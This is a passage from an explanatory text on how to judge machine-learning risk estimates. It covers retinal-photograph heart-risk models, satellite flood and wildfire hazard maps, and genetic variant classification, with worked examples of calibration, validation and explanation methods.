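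*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2018) made the idea widely known. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on about 13,000 others. From the photographs alone, the networks estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with about 7 years if one guessed the average age for everyone. They also distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although nobody had thought that a retina showed a person's sex.

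Another network predicted major cardiac events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70. The preprint *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) compares the network with other ways of predicting events in the same people, volunteers in the British health study UK Biobank.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
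| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| The same five facts and the photograph | 0.73 | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.76 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

The photograph predicted cardiovascular events about as well as SCORE, but adding it to SCORE did not improve the predictions. Five facts that a nurse can collect with scales, a blood pressure cuff and a few questions did at least as well as the photograph, and neither method needs a blood test. Only about 1% of the volunteers had an event, so the confidence intervals are wide and the study could have missed a small benefit. UK Biobank's cholesterol results weren't available at the time, so the comparison can't show whether a photograph could replace a cholesterol test.

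### Attention maps from a different model

To find out which parts of the eye mattered, the Google team made 100 attention maps for each risk factor. Three ophthalmologists recorded the features that each map highlighted, without knowing which factor it was for. They agreed that blood vessels were highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic blood pressure, 95% of those for age and 91% of those for smoking, but only 1% of those for body mass index. The maps for sex most often highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

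This evaluation was more careful than most work on heatmaps, because the ophthalmologists couldn't favour the features they expected for each factor. The differences between factors also show that the maps didn't just highlight the vessels in every photograph. The lack of a pattern for body mass index makes sense, because the main network predicted it only slightly better than guessing the average would.

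The main results were averages over ten large networks with 22 million parameters each. For the maps, however, the team trained a separate, smaller and less accurate network for each factor. The published abstract nevertheless claims that the trained models "used anatomical features, such as the optic disc or blood vessels".

The maps are reasonable evidence that the vessels contain enough information for a small network to estimate blood pressure, but they can't show where the large networks got their information. In the chest X-ray tests described earlier, even two networks of the same type, trained on the same images, often produced quite different heatmaps. The ophthalmologists' ratings cover seven risk factors but not cardiac events, so they provide no evidence about the risk estimate itself, even for a small network.

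### Training on a stand-in

Heart attacks are hard to train a model on because they are rare and take years to happen. The roughly 60,000 UK Biobank volunteers in the Google study had 631 cardiac events in five years. Developers therefore often use a stand-in label, something they can measure now that tends to go with the event. For retinal models, common stand-ins are the output of an ordinary risk calculator and the amount of calcium in the heart's arteries, which a CT scan can measure.

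Calcium is a sensible choice because it reflects the build-up that leads to heart attacks. But a model trained on it uses the photograph to predict calcium, which is then used to predict heart attacks, and each step loses information. Suppose half of a group have calcium in their arteries, and 8% of them will have a heart attack within ten years, compared with 2% of the others. A retinal model correctly identifies 75% of the people with calcium and 75% of those without it. If the photograph contains no other information about heart attacks, 6.5% of the people the model flags will have one, compared with 3.5% of the rest. Although the model detects calcium fairly well, the risk differs less than twofold between the people it flags and the rest, compared with fourfold between people with and without calcium.

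### Reti-CVD: three bands

Reti-CVD, from the South Korean company Mediwhale, sorts people into low, moderate and high risk from a photograph. It grew out of an earlier model, RetiCAC, trained to predict coronary calcium. The best overview is a July 2026 review by Rho, Kang and colleagues, *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*. They point out that no public source explains whether the two models are the same network, so good results for RetiCAC may not apply to Reti-CVD.

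There have been three main studies of Reti-CVD:

| People | What researchers compared it with | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,260 in UK Biobank | Later cardiovascular events | A modest improvement when added to QRISK3, a British calculator | The researchers tuned the bands on the same people |
| 55,070 in UK Biobank and Singapore | Ordinary risk calculators | Found 82.7% of those the American calculator put at intermediate or high risk, and cleared 87.6% of the others | Agreement with a calculator isn't prediction of events |
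| 1,106 at one Korean centre | Later cardiovascular events | C-index of 0.751 | Only 33 events |

The C-index is similar to the AUC but also accounts for when events happen. A value of 0.751 is respectable, but it is very uncertain because it is based on 33 events. Most of the evidence also comes from one research group.

Rho and colleagues found that studies reported calibration inconsistently or not at all. Calibration matters even for a model that outputs risk bands, because a doctor needs to know how much risk "high" means. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Waist Circumference Modifies the Association Between a Deep Learning-Derived Retinal Biomarker* that people in the high band had a ten-year risk of about 13% in UK Biobank. But UK Biobank volunteers were healthier than most people, so the same band could mean a higher risk in an ordinary clinic.

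The bands are based on a score from 0 to 1, which is as easy to misread as the sepsis score. Jung and colleagues compared it with heart scans of 237 Korean adults. Half of them had calcium in their arteries, but the average score was only 0.12, so the score isn't the probability of having calcium. The developers had adjusted it as an index of cardiovascular risk, but there is too little evidence on its calibration to say that 0.12 means a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke.

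The score alone detected calcium with an AUC of 0.735. Age, blood pressure, smoking and other ordinary risk factors together reached 0.80, and adding the score left that at 0.80. This is discouraging for a model that was first built to predict calcium, although the study was small and didn't follow people to see who had a heart attack. All four people who wrote the July review also worked on this study with a Mediwhale employee, so they are not entirely independent of the company, which makes their criticisms more persuasive.

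In November 2026, Mediwhale (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its retinal software for assessing cardiovascular risk. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*, identifies the product as Dr Noon CVD, the commercial version of Reti-CVD, and says it is used to predict ten-year risk. The clearance was a 510(k), which generally requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Yesil notes that clearance doesn't show that patients do better.

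As of the July review, no trial had tested whether they do. Such a trial would need many patients and several years, but South Korea authorised the software in 2022, so there has been time to start one.

### CLAiR: yes or no at 7.5%

Toku's CLAiR gives a yes-or-no output. It flags people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 7.5% or more, the level at which American doctors commonly considered statins before the 2026 guideline. The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) describes a trial with 874 people aged 40 to 75 at ten American eye clinics and primary care sites. None had known heart disease or took cholesterol-lowering drugs.

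Each participant had a retinal photograph and an ordinary risk assessment, including a cholesterol test, on the same visit. The ordinary calculator gave 26% of them a risk of 7.5% or more. CLAiR flagged 91.1% of these people (its sensitivity) and cleared 86.2% of the others (its specificity). Toku funded the trial. The lead author, Michael McConnell, is Toku's chief health officer and was also an author of the Google study.

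How likely a flagged person is to have elevated risk depends on how common elevated risk is among the people photographed. The table applies the trial's results to 1,000 people in two settings. The second setting could be an optician's practice with younger customers.

| Per 1,000 people | 26% at elevated risk, as in the trial | 10% at elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| At or above 7.5% on the calculator | 260 | 100 |
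| Flagged by CLAiR | 339 | 215 |
| Flagged, and the calculator agrees | 237 (70% of those flagged) | 91 (42% of those flagged) |
| Not flagged, but at or above 7.5% | 23 | 9 |

In the second setting, most of the people CLAiR sends to a doctor would be below the threshold. The real figure might be better than 42%, because younger people are less likely to be just under the threshold, where mistakes are most likely. Even so, the needless referrals would use up appointments and cause worry. Some people would also get no result, since the software could use only 94% of the trial's images.

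The 70% means that 70% of the flagged people would get the same answer from another risk calculator, not that 70% would have a heart attack. If the flagged people above the threshold have an average ten-year risk of 12%, and those below it 4%, about 32 of the 339 people flagged in the first setting would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, or roughly one in ten. The trial didn't follow participants to see how many did, so CLAiR is counted as correct when it repeats the calculator's errors.

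The 7.5% threshold is also out of date for American patients. If the trial used the older risk equations, as its threshold suggests, someone with a 6% risk would have a risk of just over 3% on the 2026 equations. That is high enough for a discussion about statins, but CLAiR would label this person as not elevated if it worked as intended.

Toku planned to submit the trial's results to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency does not appear to have announced a decision by the end of November 2026.

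### How much of this is age?

Risk calculators weight age heavily, and a neural network can estimate age from a retinal photograph to within a few years. A retinal model could therefore often match a calculator's results without detecting any damage to the blood vessels. A match based on age would be a poor reason to buy a retinal camera, because clinics already know their patients' ages.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of 34,652 UK Biobank volunteers to predict their calculated ten-year cardiovascular risk. It identified people at high risk with an AUC of 0.874. When the researchers removed features such as the vessels and colours from the photographs, the network did only slightly worse. They concluded that it had learned to predict risk mainly from signs of age and sex.

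Attention maps could not have shown whether a network detects damage from high blood pressure or only age. In the Google study, nearly all the maps for both age and systolic blood pressure highlighted the vessels, so a map that highlights them fits either explanation.

Lin's result doesn't show that CLAiR works in the same way. Toku could find out by comparing CLAiR with a simple program that gets only each participant's age and sex. If that program found 85% of the people above the threshold, at the same specificity, the photograph would add only about six percentage points. The American College of Cardiology's announcement includes no such comparison.

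Reporting the results separately for each age group would also help. A model that detects only age would flag a healthy 70-year-old with a risk of 12% but miss a 45-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and a risk of 9%. Such smokers may be a small share of the people above the threshold, so missing nearly all of them might barely lower the overall sensitivity. But a photograph would be most useful for them, because their age doesn't suggest a high risk.

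Retinal photographs probably contain some information about cardiovascular risk beyond age. Syed, Trucco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, trained a network on actual heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among Scottish people with type 2 diabetes. They tested it on 1,241 others, 288 of whom had one of these events within ten years. The network and the standard American risk calculator both had an AUC of 0.697. After the researchers adjusted for the calculator's estimate, which takes age into account, each extra percentage point in the network's estimate was still associated with a 3% higher rate of events.

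Combining the photograph, the calculator and a genetic risk score raised the AUC slightly, to 0.728, and part of that improvement may have come from the genetic score.

### From the photograph to a statin

Suppose a 55-year-old man who hasn't seen a doctor for years has his eyes photographed at an optician's, and CLAiR labels his risk "elevated". The label is a good reason to see a doctor but not to start a statin. The doctor would measure his blood pressure and cholesterol and enter them into a standard risk calculator. After that, the label would add little, because the trial tested CLAiR only as a way of predicting the calculator's result. Its benefit depends on whether people like him go to the doctor. McConnell says that CLAiR wouldn't replace the standard assessment and that clinics need clear ways to refer people.

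A three-way band may be more useful after the ordinary assessment, for patients near a treatment threshold. In UK Biobank, people with a borderline QRISK3 estimate of 7.5% to 10% who were also in Reti-CVD's high band had a risk above 10%. Rho and colleagues suggest that such a result could prompt further tests and a discussion about treatment. They also warn that a low band should not lead a doctor to reduce treatment for someone whose ordinary estimate is high. Nobody has tested these proposals in a trial.

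Hospitals already use the software in roughly this way. *Retinal Photos Can Help Assess Cardiovascular Health, Too* (Jang, 2026) reports that Ilsan Paik Hospital in South Korea has adopted Dr Noon CVD. Doctors there can consult the result when deciding whether to recommend more tests or lifestyle changes. A calcium scan is still better evidence about calcium than a photograph.

A well-calibrated percentage lets the doctor weigh the benefits of treatment against its harms. Syed's network estimates risk as a percentage, which ranged from 2% to 15% in the lowest third of patients, 15% to 28% in the middle third and 28% to 59% in the highest third. If a statin prevents a quarter of events, it would prevent an event in about 4 of every 100 patients at 16% risk and about 7 of every 100 at 27%, although both groups are in the middle third. Most of these patients would be above any common threshold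 for a statin, so the percentage may matter more for choosing who gets newer and more expensive diabetes drugs.

A retinal model might also be better calibrated than an existing calculator. The American calculator gave Syed's test patients an average risk of 35%, but only 23% had an event. Some patients were not followed for the full ten years, so the true ten-year rate is probably somewhat higher, but the calculator still seems to have overestimated their risk. The retinal estimates look closer to what happened, but only a calibration plot could confirm this.

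A percentage can also show change over time. In Syed's study, patients whose retinal estimate rose most between two photographs taken up to three years apart were more likely to have an event later. A patient could go from 16% to 27% and stay in the middle third, so a doctor who was told only which third the patient was in would miss the rise.

A heatmap helps least in deciding whether to prescribe a statin. Syed and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM heatmaps for all their test patients and found that the optic disc, the vessels and the macula, which provides sharp central vision, mattered most. These are the main visible structures of the retina, so the result rules out very little. For one patient, a heatmap might show that the network had responded to a reflection or to the edge of the photograph, and the clinic should then take another. If it highlights a vessel, it doesn't show the doctor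 whether the vessel is too narrow, too twisted or just old. There is also nothing to treat at that spot, because the danger is in the arteries of the heart and brain.

Measurements of the vessels would be easier to check. In *Explainable retinal deep learning for cardiovascular risk stratification*, Sathya and Magesh (2026) propose a system that links its estimate to the width, twisting and branching angles of the vessels, and shows how changing a vessel would change the estimate. They report an AUC of 0.94, but they tested the system on public collections of photographs that other researchers assembled mainly to study eye disease and trace blood vessels. These collections don't appear to record who later had a heart attack, so the AUC is not good evidence that the system predicts heart attacks.

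Descriptions of a model can also easily give the false impression that it measures vessels. Jung and colleagues write that Mediwhale's software analyses the diameter and twisting of the vessels. A month later, Rho and colleagues, including four of the same people, wrote that Reti-CVD learns from the whole image instead of explicitly measuring vessels. The company hasn't published the network's design, so doctors can't consult it to see which description is right.

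Other researchers have built software that does measure vessel width and estimates risk from it, though Rho and colleagues say it is still at the research stage. With such a system, the 55-year-old man's doctor could see that his small arteries were unusually narrow and check this in the photograph. Narrow arteries are a marker of high blood pressure, so it would be sensible for the doctor to measure his blood pressure next and treat it if it is high.

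## Satellite and aerial images: hazard and damage maps

A retinal photograph leads to one risk estimate for one patient. A satellite image covers thousands of homes, fields and roads, so a model has to give each place its own estimate. The result is a hazard map, and developers usually make one like this:

1. They divide the area into cells, often squares 10 to 30 metres wide.
2. For each cell they collect data from satellites, terrain maps and weather records, such as its slope, its height above the nearest river and the rain forecast for tomorrow.
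3. They train a model on past events, so that it learns which combinations of data went with flooding, landslides or fire.
4. They run the model on every cell and colour the map by the estimated risk.

*Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) describes the main kinds of image. Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, including infrared light that people can't see. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud, which is useful during a flood. Lidar measures the height of the ground with laser pulses.

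Developers often combine the colours in an image into an index. The best-known one measures how green the vegetation is:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared. The vegetation index NDVI is the difference between near-infrared and red reflectance divided by their sum. A meadow that reflects 40% of the near-infrared and 10% of the red has an NDVI of 0.6, while bare soil that reflects 25% of the near-infrared and 20% of the red has an NDVI of 0.11. A similar index, NDMI, replaces red with a longer infrared wavelength that water absorbs, so it indicates how moist the vegetation is.

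Many landslide maps show susceptibility, which is how prone a slope is to landslides over no specified period. *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) uses SHAP to explain susceptibility scores, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. Developers often train susceptibility models on equal numbers of landslide cells and stable cells. If one mapped cell in 1,000 has a landslide, a score of 90% from such a model corresponds to a risk of about 0.9%.

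### Damage labels

A model can compare images taken before and after a disaster and give each building a damage label. Inspectors from CAL FIRE, California's fire agency, sort buildings into five classes, from "no damage" to "destroyed" (more than 50% damaged), and developers can train models on their records.

A damage map describes an event that has already happened, but its labels may still be uncertain. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, studied the Palisades fire, which started in Los Angeles on 7 January 2025 and burned about 95 square kilometres. Burn severity, calculated from satellite images taken before and after the fire, averaged 159 around undamaged buildings and 236 around destroyed ones, but the values overlapped so much that severity was a poor guide to whether a particular house had survived. An inspector with limited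 time would therefore benefit from seeing which labels are doubtful.

### Who has to act, and by when

The same map can be useful to one person and too late for another. These are typical deadlines:

| Action-taker | Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flood duty officer | Whether to warn or evacuate a street | Hours before the water arrives |
| Road authority | Whether to close a mountain road | Before heavy rain loosens the slope |
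| Rescue coordinator | Which collapsed buildings to search first | Hours to a few days |
| Damage inspector | Which homes to visit first | Days to weeks |
| Town planner | Where to allow building or pay for stronger roofs | Months to years |

The same two researchers, Farajpoor and Narimani, make this point in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), a review of 137 studies. A flood map made from a satellite image shows the water at the moment the satellite passed, which may be after the peak. The map can help inspectors, but even a perfect one doesn't show that the model could have warned anybody. Running the model is also only part of the delay, because obtaining, correcting and checking the image can take much longer.

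### Three cells and two colours

Suppose a town can protect any cell against tomorrow's flood for 1 unit, say €1,000, and thereby avoid a loss of 10 units. By the cost-loss rule, protection is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1/10, or 10%. But the town's map colours cells red at a risk of 50% or more and green below that. The table also shows a more expensive measure that costs 3 units and avoids the same loss.

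| Risk of flooding | Colour on the map | Average gain from the measure costing 1 | Average gain from the measure costing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Green | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 20% | Green | +1 | −1 |
| 60% | Red | +5 | +3 |

The map makes the cell at 20% look as safe as the one at 5%, so the town leaves the 20% cell unprotected and loses €1,000 on average. With 500 such cells, the average total loss is €500,000.

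Starting the red at 10% corrects this for the cheaper measure. But a crew with time to protect only one cell can no longer see that protecting the cell at 60% is worth five times as much as protecting the one at 20%. Anyone who followed the map when deciding on the more expensive measure would also waste money on the cell at 20%. Residents need a plain instruction to stay or leave, but the town can keep the percentages and set a separate threshold for each measure.

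Even correct percentages don't show which cells will flood together. If 100 cells each have a 20% chance of flooding, 20 will flood on average. The number will usually be close to 20 if each cell depends on its own drain, but if all of them lie behind one embankment, there is an 80% chance that none will flood and a 20% chance that all 100 will. A town that prepares shelter for the residents of 20 cells would be badly short if all 100 flooded.

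### The uncertainty layer

An uncertainty layer is a second map that shows how well founded each estimate is. Developers can make one by colouring each cell according to how much the models in an ensemble disagree about it. If a town has a day to spare, the layer can help it decide where to send a surveyor.

As with the hospital ensembles, agreement between the models doesn't prove they are right. *Evolution of Data-driven Single- and Multi-Hazard Susceptibility Mapping* (2025) lists errors in landslide inventories as one source of uncertainty. If nobody recorded landslides in a remote valley, every model may rate the valley as safe, and the uncertainty layer won't flag it. Conformal prediction based on the same records wouldn't reveal the error either.

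Most researchers don't provide such a layer. Farajpoor and Narimani reviewed 137 studies and found that only 16 used any method related to uncertainty, and two explicitly calibrated their probabilities.

### Why neighbouring cells flatter a model

Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. This test can be misleading for maps, because neighbouring places resemble each other. If a fire destroys a whole street and the test set includes number 12, the training set probably includes numbers 10 and 14. The model can get number 12 right by learning that houses at this height and distance from the hills burned down, even if that is true only on this street.

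Spatial validation tests a model on whole areas that were kept out of its training. For the Palisades fire, Farajpoor and Narimani used 9,883 inspected homes, 5,566 of which the fire had destroyed. They trained their models on data from before the fire, such as vegetation, terrain and the number of nearby buildings, and tested them first on random homes and then on held-out one-kilometre squares.

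| Model | AUC, random homes | AUC, separate squares |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, all kinds of data | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, all kinds of data | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost, terrain and distance to wildland only | 0.80 | 0.70 |

XGBoost ranked homes much less well in new neighbourhoods, and its advantage over logistic regression disappeared.

The probabilities got worse too. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. XGBoost's score rose from 0.112 to 0.213. Giving every home the base rate of 56% would score about 0.246, so the model was only slightly better than that in new neighbourhoods. Its calibration slope was 0.69, so its estimates were too extreme, while logistic regression had a slope of 1.02.

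XGBoost's AUC also depends on the size of the squares. It was 0.81 with 500-metre squares, probably because more of the test homes had training homes close by. Even the one-kilometre test covers only one fire, with the same wind and the same fire crews, so it can't show how the model would do in the next fire.

Testing on a random split is still appropriate for some tasks. If inspectors have visited half the houses on every street and want a model to fill in the rest, the unvisited houses have inspected neighbours. But the result doesn't show that the model will work somewhere new. In the review, 48 studies relied on a random split for their main result and seven on spatial blocks, while 31 tested their models on a separate event, such as another flood.

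### From burned houses to advice about plants

In the Palisades logistic regression, homes with greener surroundings 30 to 100 metres away were more likely to burn down. An increase of one standard deviation in greenness multiplied the odds of destruction by 1.74, which would raise a risk of 50% to about 64%. A list of reasons for one home might therefore put "vegetation" near the top, and its owner might take that as a reason to cut down trees.

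But that figure compares homes whose vegetation is equally moist. Where vegetation 100 to 300 metres away was one standard deviation moister, the odds of destruction were 0.52 times as high. Clearing plants can change both greenness and moisture. If a whole neighbourhood cleared its trees and both measurements fell by one standard deviation, the drop in greenness would divide the odds by 1.74 and the drop in moisture would multiply them by 1.92. With everything else unchanged, the model's odds of destruction would rise by about 10%.

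This doesn't show that clearing trees is dangerous, because the model captures only associations with destruction. For example, owners who irrigate their gardens may also maintain their roofs. Within 30 metres of the house, greenness had no clear association with destruction and tree cover was associated with a slightly lower risk, so these figures support clearing even less. The satellite data also can't show individual shrubs, fences or dry leaves against a wall, which is where an owner can do the most to reduce the risk.

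Destruction was most strongly associated with the number of buildings within 100 metres. An increase of one standard deviation in that number multiplied the odds of destruction by about four, and SHAP values from the XGBoost model rose sharply above 50 to 60 buildings. Farajpoor and Narimani warn against using that range as a planning limit. They suggest using their estimates to decide which neighbourhoods to inspect first, but they don't report that any agency has done so.

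### An attribution study and the five-foot rule

In *Fire risk to structures in California's Wildland-Urban Interface*, Zamanialaei, San Martin and colleagues (2025) combined CAL FIRE's building inspections after five fires between 2017 and 2020 with aerial measurements of vegetation. They also simulated each fire to estimate how long the flames were near each building and how many embers landed there. XGBoost was 82% accurate in predicting which of about 47,000 buildings would survive, compared with 78% for logistic regression.

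According to SHAP, the distance to other buildings had the most influence on the predictions, followed by the material of the outer walls and the year of construction. In the Tubbs fire, the length of the flames mattered most. Distance to vegetation came eighth out of ten. Owners can clear vegetation more easily than they can move a house, so the ranking does not show what they should do first.

The researchers instead recommend both improving the building and clearing the first five feet around it, a combination they conclude benefits owners most. They report that these measures together could hypothetically have reduced losses by 52%. That figure is an estimate from a model of past fires, and confirming it would require comparing similar homes with and without the measures.

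Missing data may also have affected the ranking of the wall material. After a fire, inspectors often can't tell what a destroyed house was made of. In the Palisades records, the type of eaves was unknown for 69.2% of destroyed buildings and 0.3% of undamaged ones, so a model could learn that "unknown" means "destroyed". Farajpoor and Narimani left out all such details for this reason. Zamanialaei and colleagues used wall, roof and window materials from the same inspection programme. Some of the apparent importance of these materials may come from the link between missing entries and destruction, unless the way they treated missing entries removed it.

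On 19 August 2026, California's Board of Forestry approved a rule for the first five feet, but there is no sign that the SHAP results prompted it. A state law had required such a rule in 2020, five years before the study, and the Wildfire Task Force's *California Board of Forestry Approves First-in-the-Nation Zone 0 Defensible Space Regulations* (2026) mentions research and professional experience only in general terms.

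California's new wildfire rules limit plants near houses (WNYC, *California passes the toughest wildfire rules in the U.S. for home landscaping*). After years of protest from homeowners, the state Board of Forestry cut the strip that must be free of anything combustible from five feet to a minimum of one (Carrier Management, 2026). Scientists say the full five feet nearly doubles a home's chance of survival. The rules cover about two million homes. They still needed approval from another state office in early September, according to BBK's *California Board of Forestry Adopts Emergency "Zone 0" Regulations Under AB 3074* (2026). The dispute was over cost and appearance, so a better explanation of the model's estimates would not have settled it.

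### Heatmaps on satellite scenes

Researchers designed most heatmap methods for ordinary photographs, where one object, such as a dog, stands out from a background. In a satellite scene, fields, roads and houses are scattered across the image, and there may be no background.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested five methods on three collections of satellite images from Europe and Asia. The models identified types of land, such as forest or farmland, so the results apply only indirectly to hazards. Each method had trouble with scattered objects:

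- For occlusion, the researchers blacked out part of a farmland scene, and the model's confidence in "farmland" rose from 90% to 99%. Plenty of farmland was still visible, and the black square looked like nothing in the training data.
- LIME tends to give every region nearly the same importance, because the answer rarely changes until most of the scene is hidden.
- Grad-CAM averages its measurements over the whole image, which can blur separate objects together. In one earlier study it marked only one of five aeroplanes.
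- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. In a scene with a lot of farmland and a small built-up area, the farmland got a similar total spread over many more pixels, so it looked almost irrelevant.
- DeepLIFT needs a reference image, as integrated gradients do. A black reference makes little sense for a thermal image, in which no real place has a value of zero.

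On a flood map, the Grad-CAM fault could lead an official to think the model had found water in one field when it had found it in five.

The researchers also examined ten metrics for judging explanations, two for each of five qualities. Faithfulness metrics involve deleting the marked pixels, as in the deletion tests described earlier, and fail for the same reason as occlusion. Localisation metrics measure whether the heatmap marks the right area, but if forest fills the whole image, every heatmap gets a perfect score. Complexity metrics give higher scores to compact heatmaps. In one forest scene, a map that marked all the trees scored 0.08, while a misleading map that marked one small area scored 0.47.

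The team tested how far each metric could be trusted by making small changes that should not affect it and large ones that should. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the two localisation metrics scored 0.51 and 0.52. A robustness metric, which measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, scored highest at 0.79. On the other robustness metric, random colouring beat every real method on two of the three collections, so a good score on that metric does not prove that an explanation is good.

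Grad-CAM did best overall, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. They also raised the reliability of one deletion test from 0.61 to 0.75 by removing the least important areas first and filling them with the image's average colour instead of black. They stress that a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

### What an explanation should answer

In their November 2026 review, Farajpoor and Narimani found explanations in 27 of the 137 studies, or 19.7%. They counted a study if it used any explanation method, even if no one had checked that the explanation was faithful.

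They want each explanation to answer a specific question, and give three examples: whether the model depends on something implausible, such as the date of the image; whether it behaves differently in different environments; and whether an input has failed. The last is probably the most useful to a duty officer. If it has rained all night but the list of reasons shows rain lowering the predicted flood risk, a gauge may be broken. The officer can check it before deciding, much as Anna's doctor could measure her blood pressure again.

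According to the review, developers should also start by establishing who will act on the model's output, by when, and what that person can know at the time. A flood model may look excellent when developers test it with corrected rainfall records that appear a week later, but the duty officer will have only that night's readings. An explanation based on the corrected records would also be useless to the officer.

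### Do explanations change emergency decisions?

No published study appears to have measured whether emergency managers make better decisions when they see the reasons for a hazard map's estimates. The review didn't record effects on users either.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments on weather warnings. In 2012 the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which people played a road maintenance manager deciding whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature, and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt didn't help by itself, but people who saw it along with the probability did best.

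This is good evidence for putting the number beside the label, at least in a simple game with known costs. It doesn't show that people also need the reasons for the number.

Impact-based warnings describe what the wind may do, such as bringing down trees and cutting off power, rather than giving only its speed. Sally Potter and colleagues tested such a warning in a 2018 survey about an imaginary storm in New Zealand. People who read it were more concerned and understood the likely effects better, but they were not significantly more likely to say they would take protective action. The respondents were members of the public, and a duty officer with a checklist and legal responsibilities may react differently.

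Researchers could test explanations directly by asking duty officers to assess past floods within a time limit. Some officers would see only the risk for each map cell, and others would also see the reasons. A few cases should include a broken rain gauge, to test whether the reasons help officers notice it.

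## Bioinformatics: disease risk from genetic variants and gene expression

A genetic test report may depend on a single letter of DNA. DNA is a sequence of about three billion letters (A, C, G and T), and genes are the stretches that contain instructions for making proteins. Everyone has rare variants, places where their sequence differs from most other people's. A missense variant is a one-letter change that replaces one of the protein's amino acids, its building blocks, with a different one. Most missense variants do little harm, but some stop the protein from working.

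Suppose a 40-year-old man with bowel cancer has a rare missense variant in MSH2, a gene whose protein helps repair DNA. Damage to this gene can cause Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel and womb cancer. A laboratory has to decide whether the man's variant is damaging. It usually can't tell by counting how many people with the variant fell ill, because hardly anyone else has it. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, report that 78% of the more than four million variants in ClinVar, a public database, come from only one laboratory each. Most of these have probably been found in just one person.

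### Five classes instead of two

Laboratories commonly use a five-class scheme that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. The probabilities below are those used in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018), which turned the scheme into a calculation.

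| Class | Probability that the variant causes disease |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Over 99% |
| Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% |
| Uncertain significance | 10% to 90% |
| Likely benign | 0.1% to 10% |
| Benign | Under 0.1% |

Forcing the laboratory to answer yes or no could harm the man's whole family. If it calls a harmless variant pathogenic and his sister tests negative for it, she may stop having colonoscopies, although the real cause of the family's cancers could still be in her DNA. If she tests positive, she may have her womb removed unnecessarily. If the laboratory calls a damaging variant benign, the family loses its chance to catch cancers early.

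Most uncertain variants are probably harmless. According to Mighton and colleagues, when laboratories reclassify an uncertain variant, they move it towards benign 75% to 95% of the time. Calling all the reclassified variants benign would therefore have missed the 5% to 25% that moved towards pathogenic, and calling them all pathogenic would have been wrong at least 75% of the time. Reclassified variants are not a random sample, so the percentages for all uncertain variants may differ.

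The probability that a variant causes disease also differs from the probability that a person who carries it will get the disease. Suppose 40% of people with a damaging variant in some gene get cancer, compared with 5% of other people. If the sister's variant is 90% likely to be damaging, her risk is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5%, or 36.5%. A report that gives only the label "likely pathogenic" leaves out the 40% figure, which varies greatly from gene to gene. ACMG's *Points to Consider Statements* lists a document in preparation on treating inherited cancer risk as a continuum.

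### Adding up the evidence

The 2015 guidelines sort evidence into four grades: supporting, moderate, strong and very strong. They then list the combinations that are enough for each class. The committee that wrote them didn't use probability theory, but Tavtigian and colleagues found that nearly all the combinations fit a simple formula:

odds afterwards = odds before × strength of each piece of evidence

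They start from a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This is reasonable when a laboratory tests a patient's relevant genes, finds about ten rare variants and expects perhaps one of them to be the cause. Very strong evidence multiplies the odds by 350, and the multiplier for each weaker grade is the square root of the multiplier for the grade above it.

| Evidence that the variant is harmful | Points | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 10% |
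|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.1 | 19% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.3 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Strong and moderate | 6 | 81 | 90% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

Suppose a reliable laboratory experiment shows that the man's altered protein can't repair DNA, which is strong evidence. The odds become 18.7 to 9, or about 68%, so the variant is still classified as uncertain. If the variant is also missing from large databases of the general population, which the 2015 guidelines count as moderate evidence, the odds become 81 to 9, or 90%, which is the threshold for "likely pathogenic".

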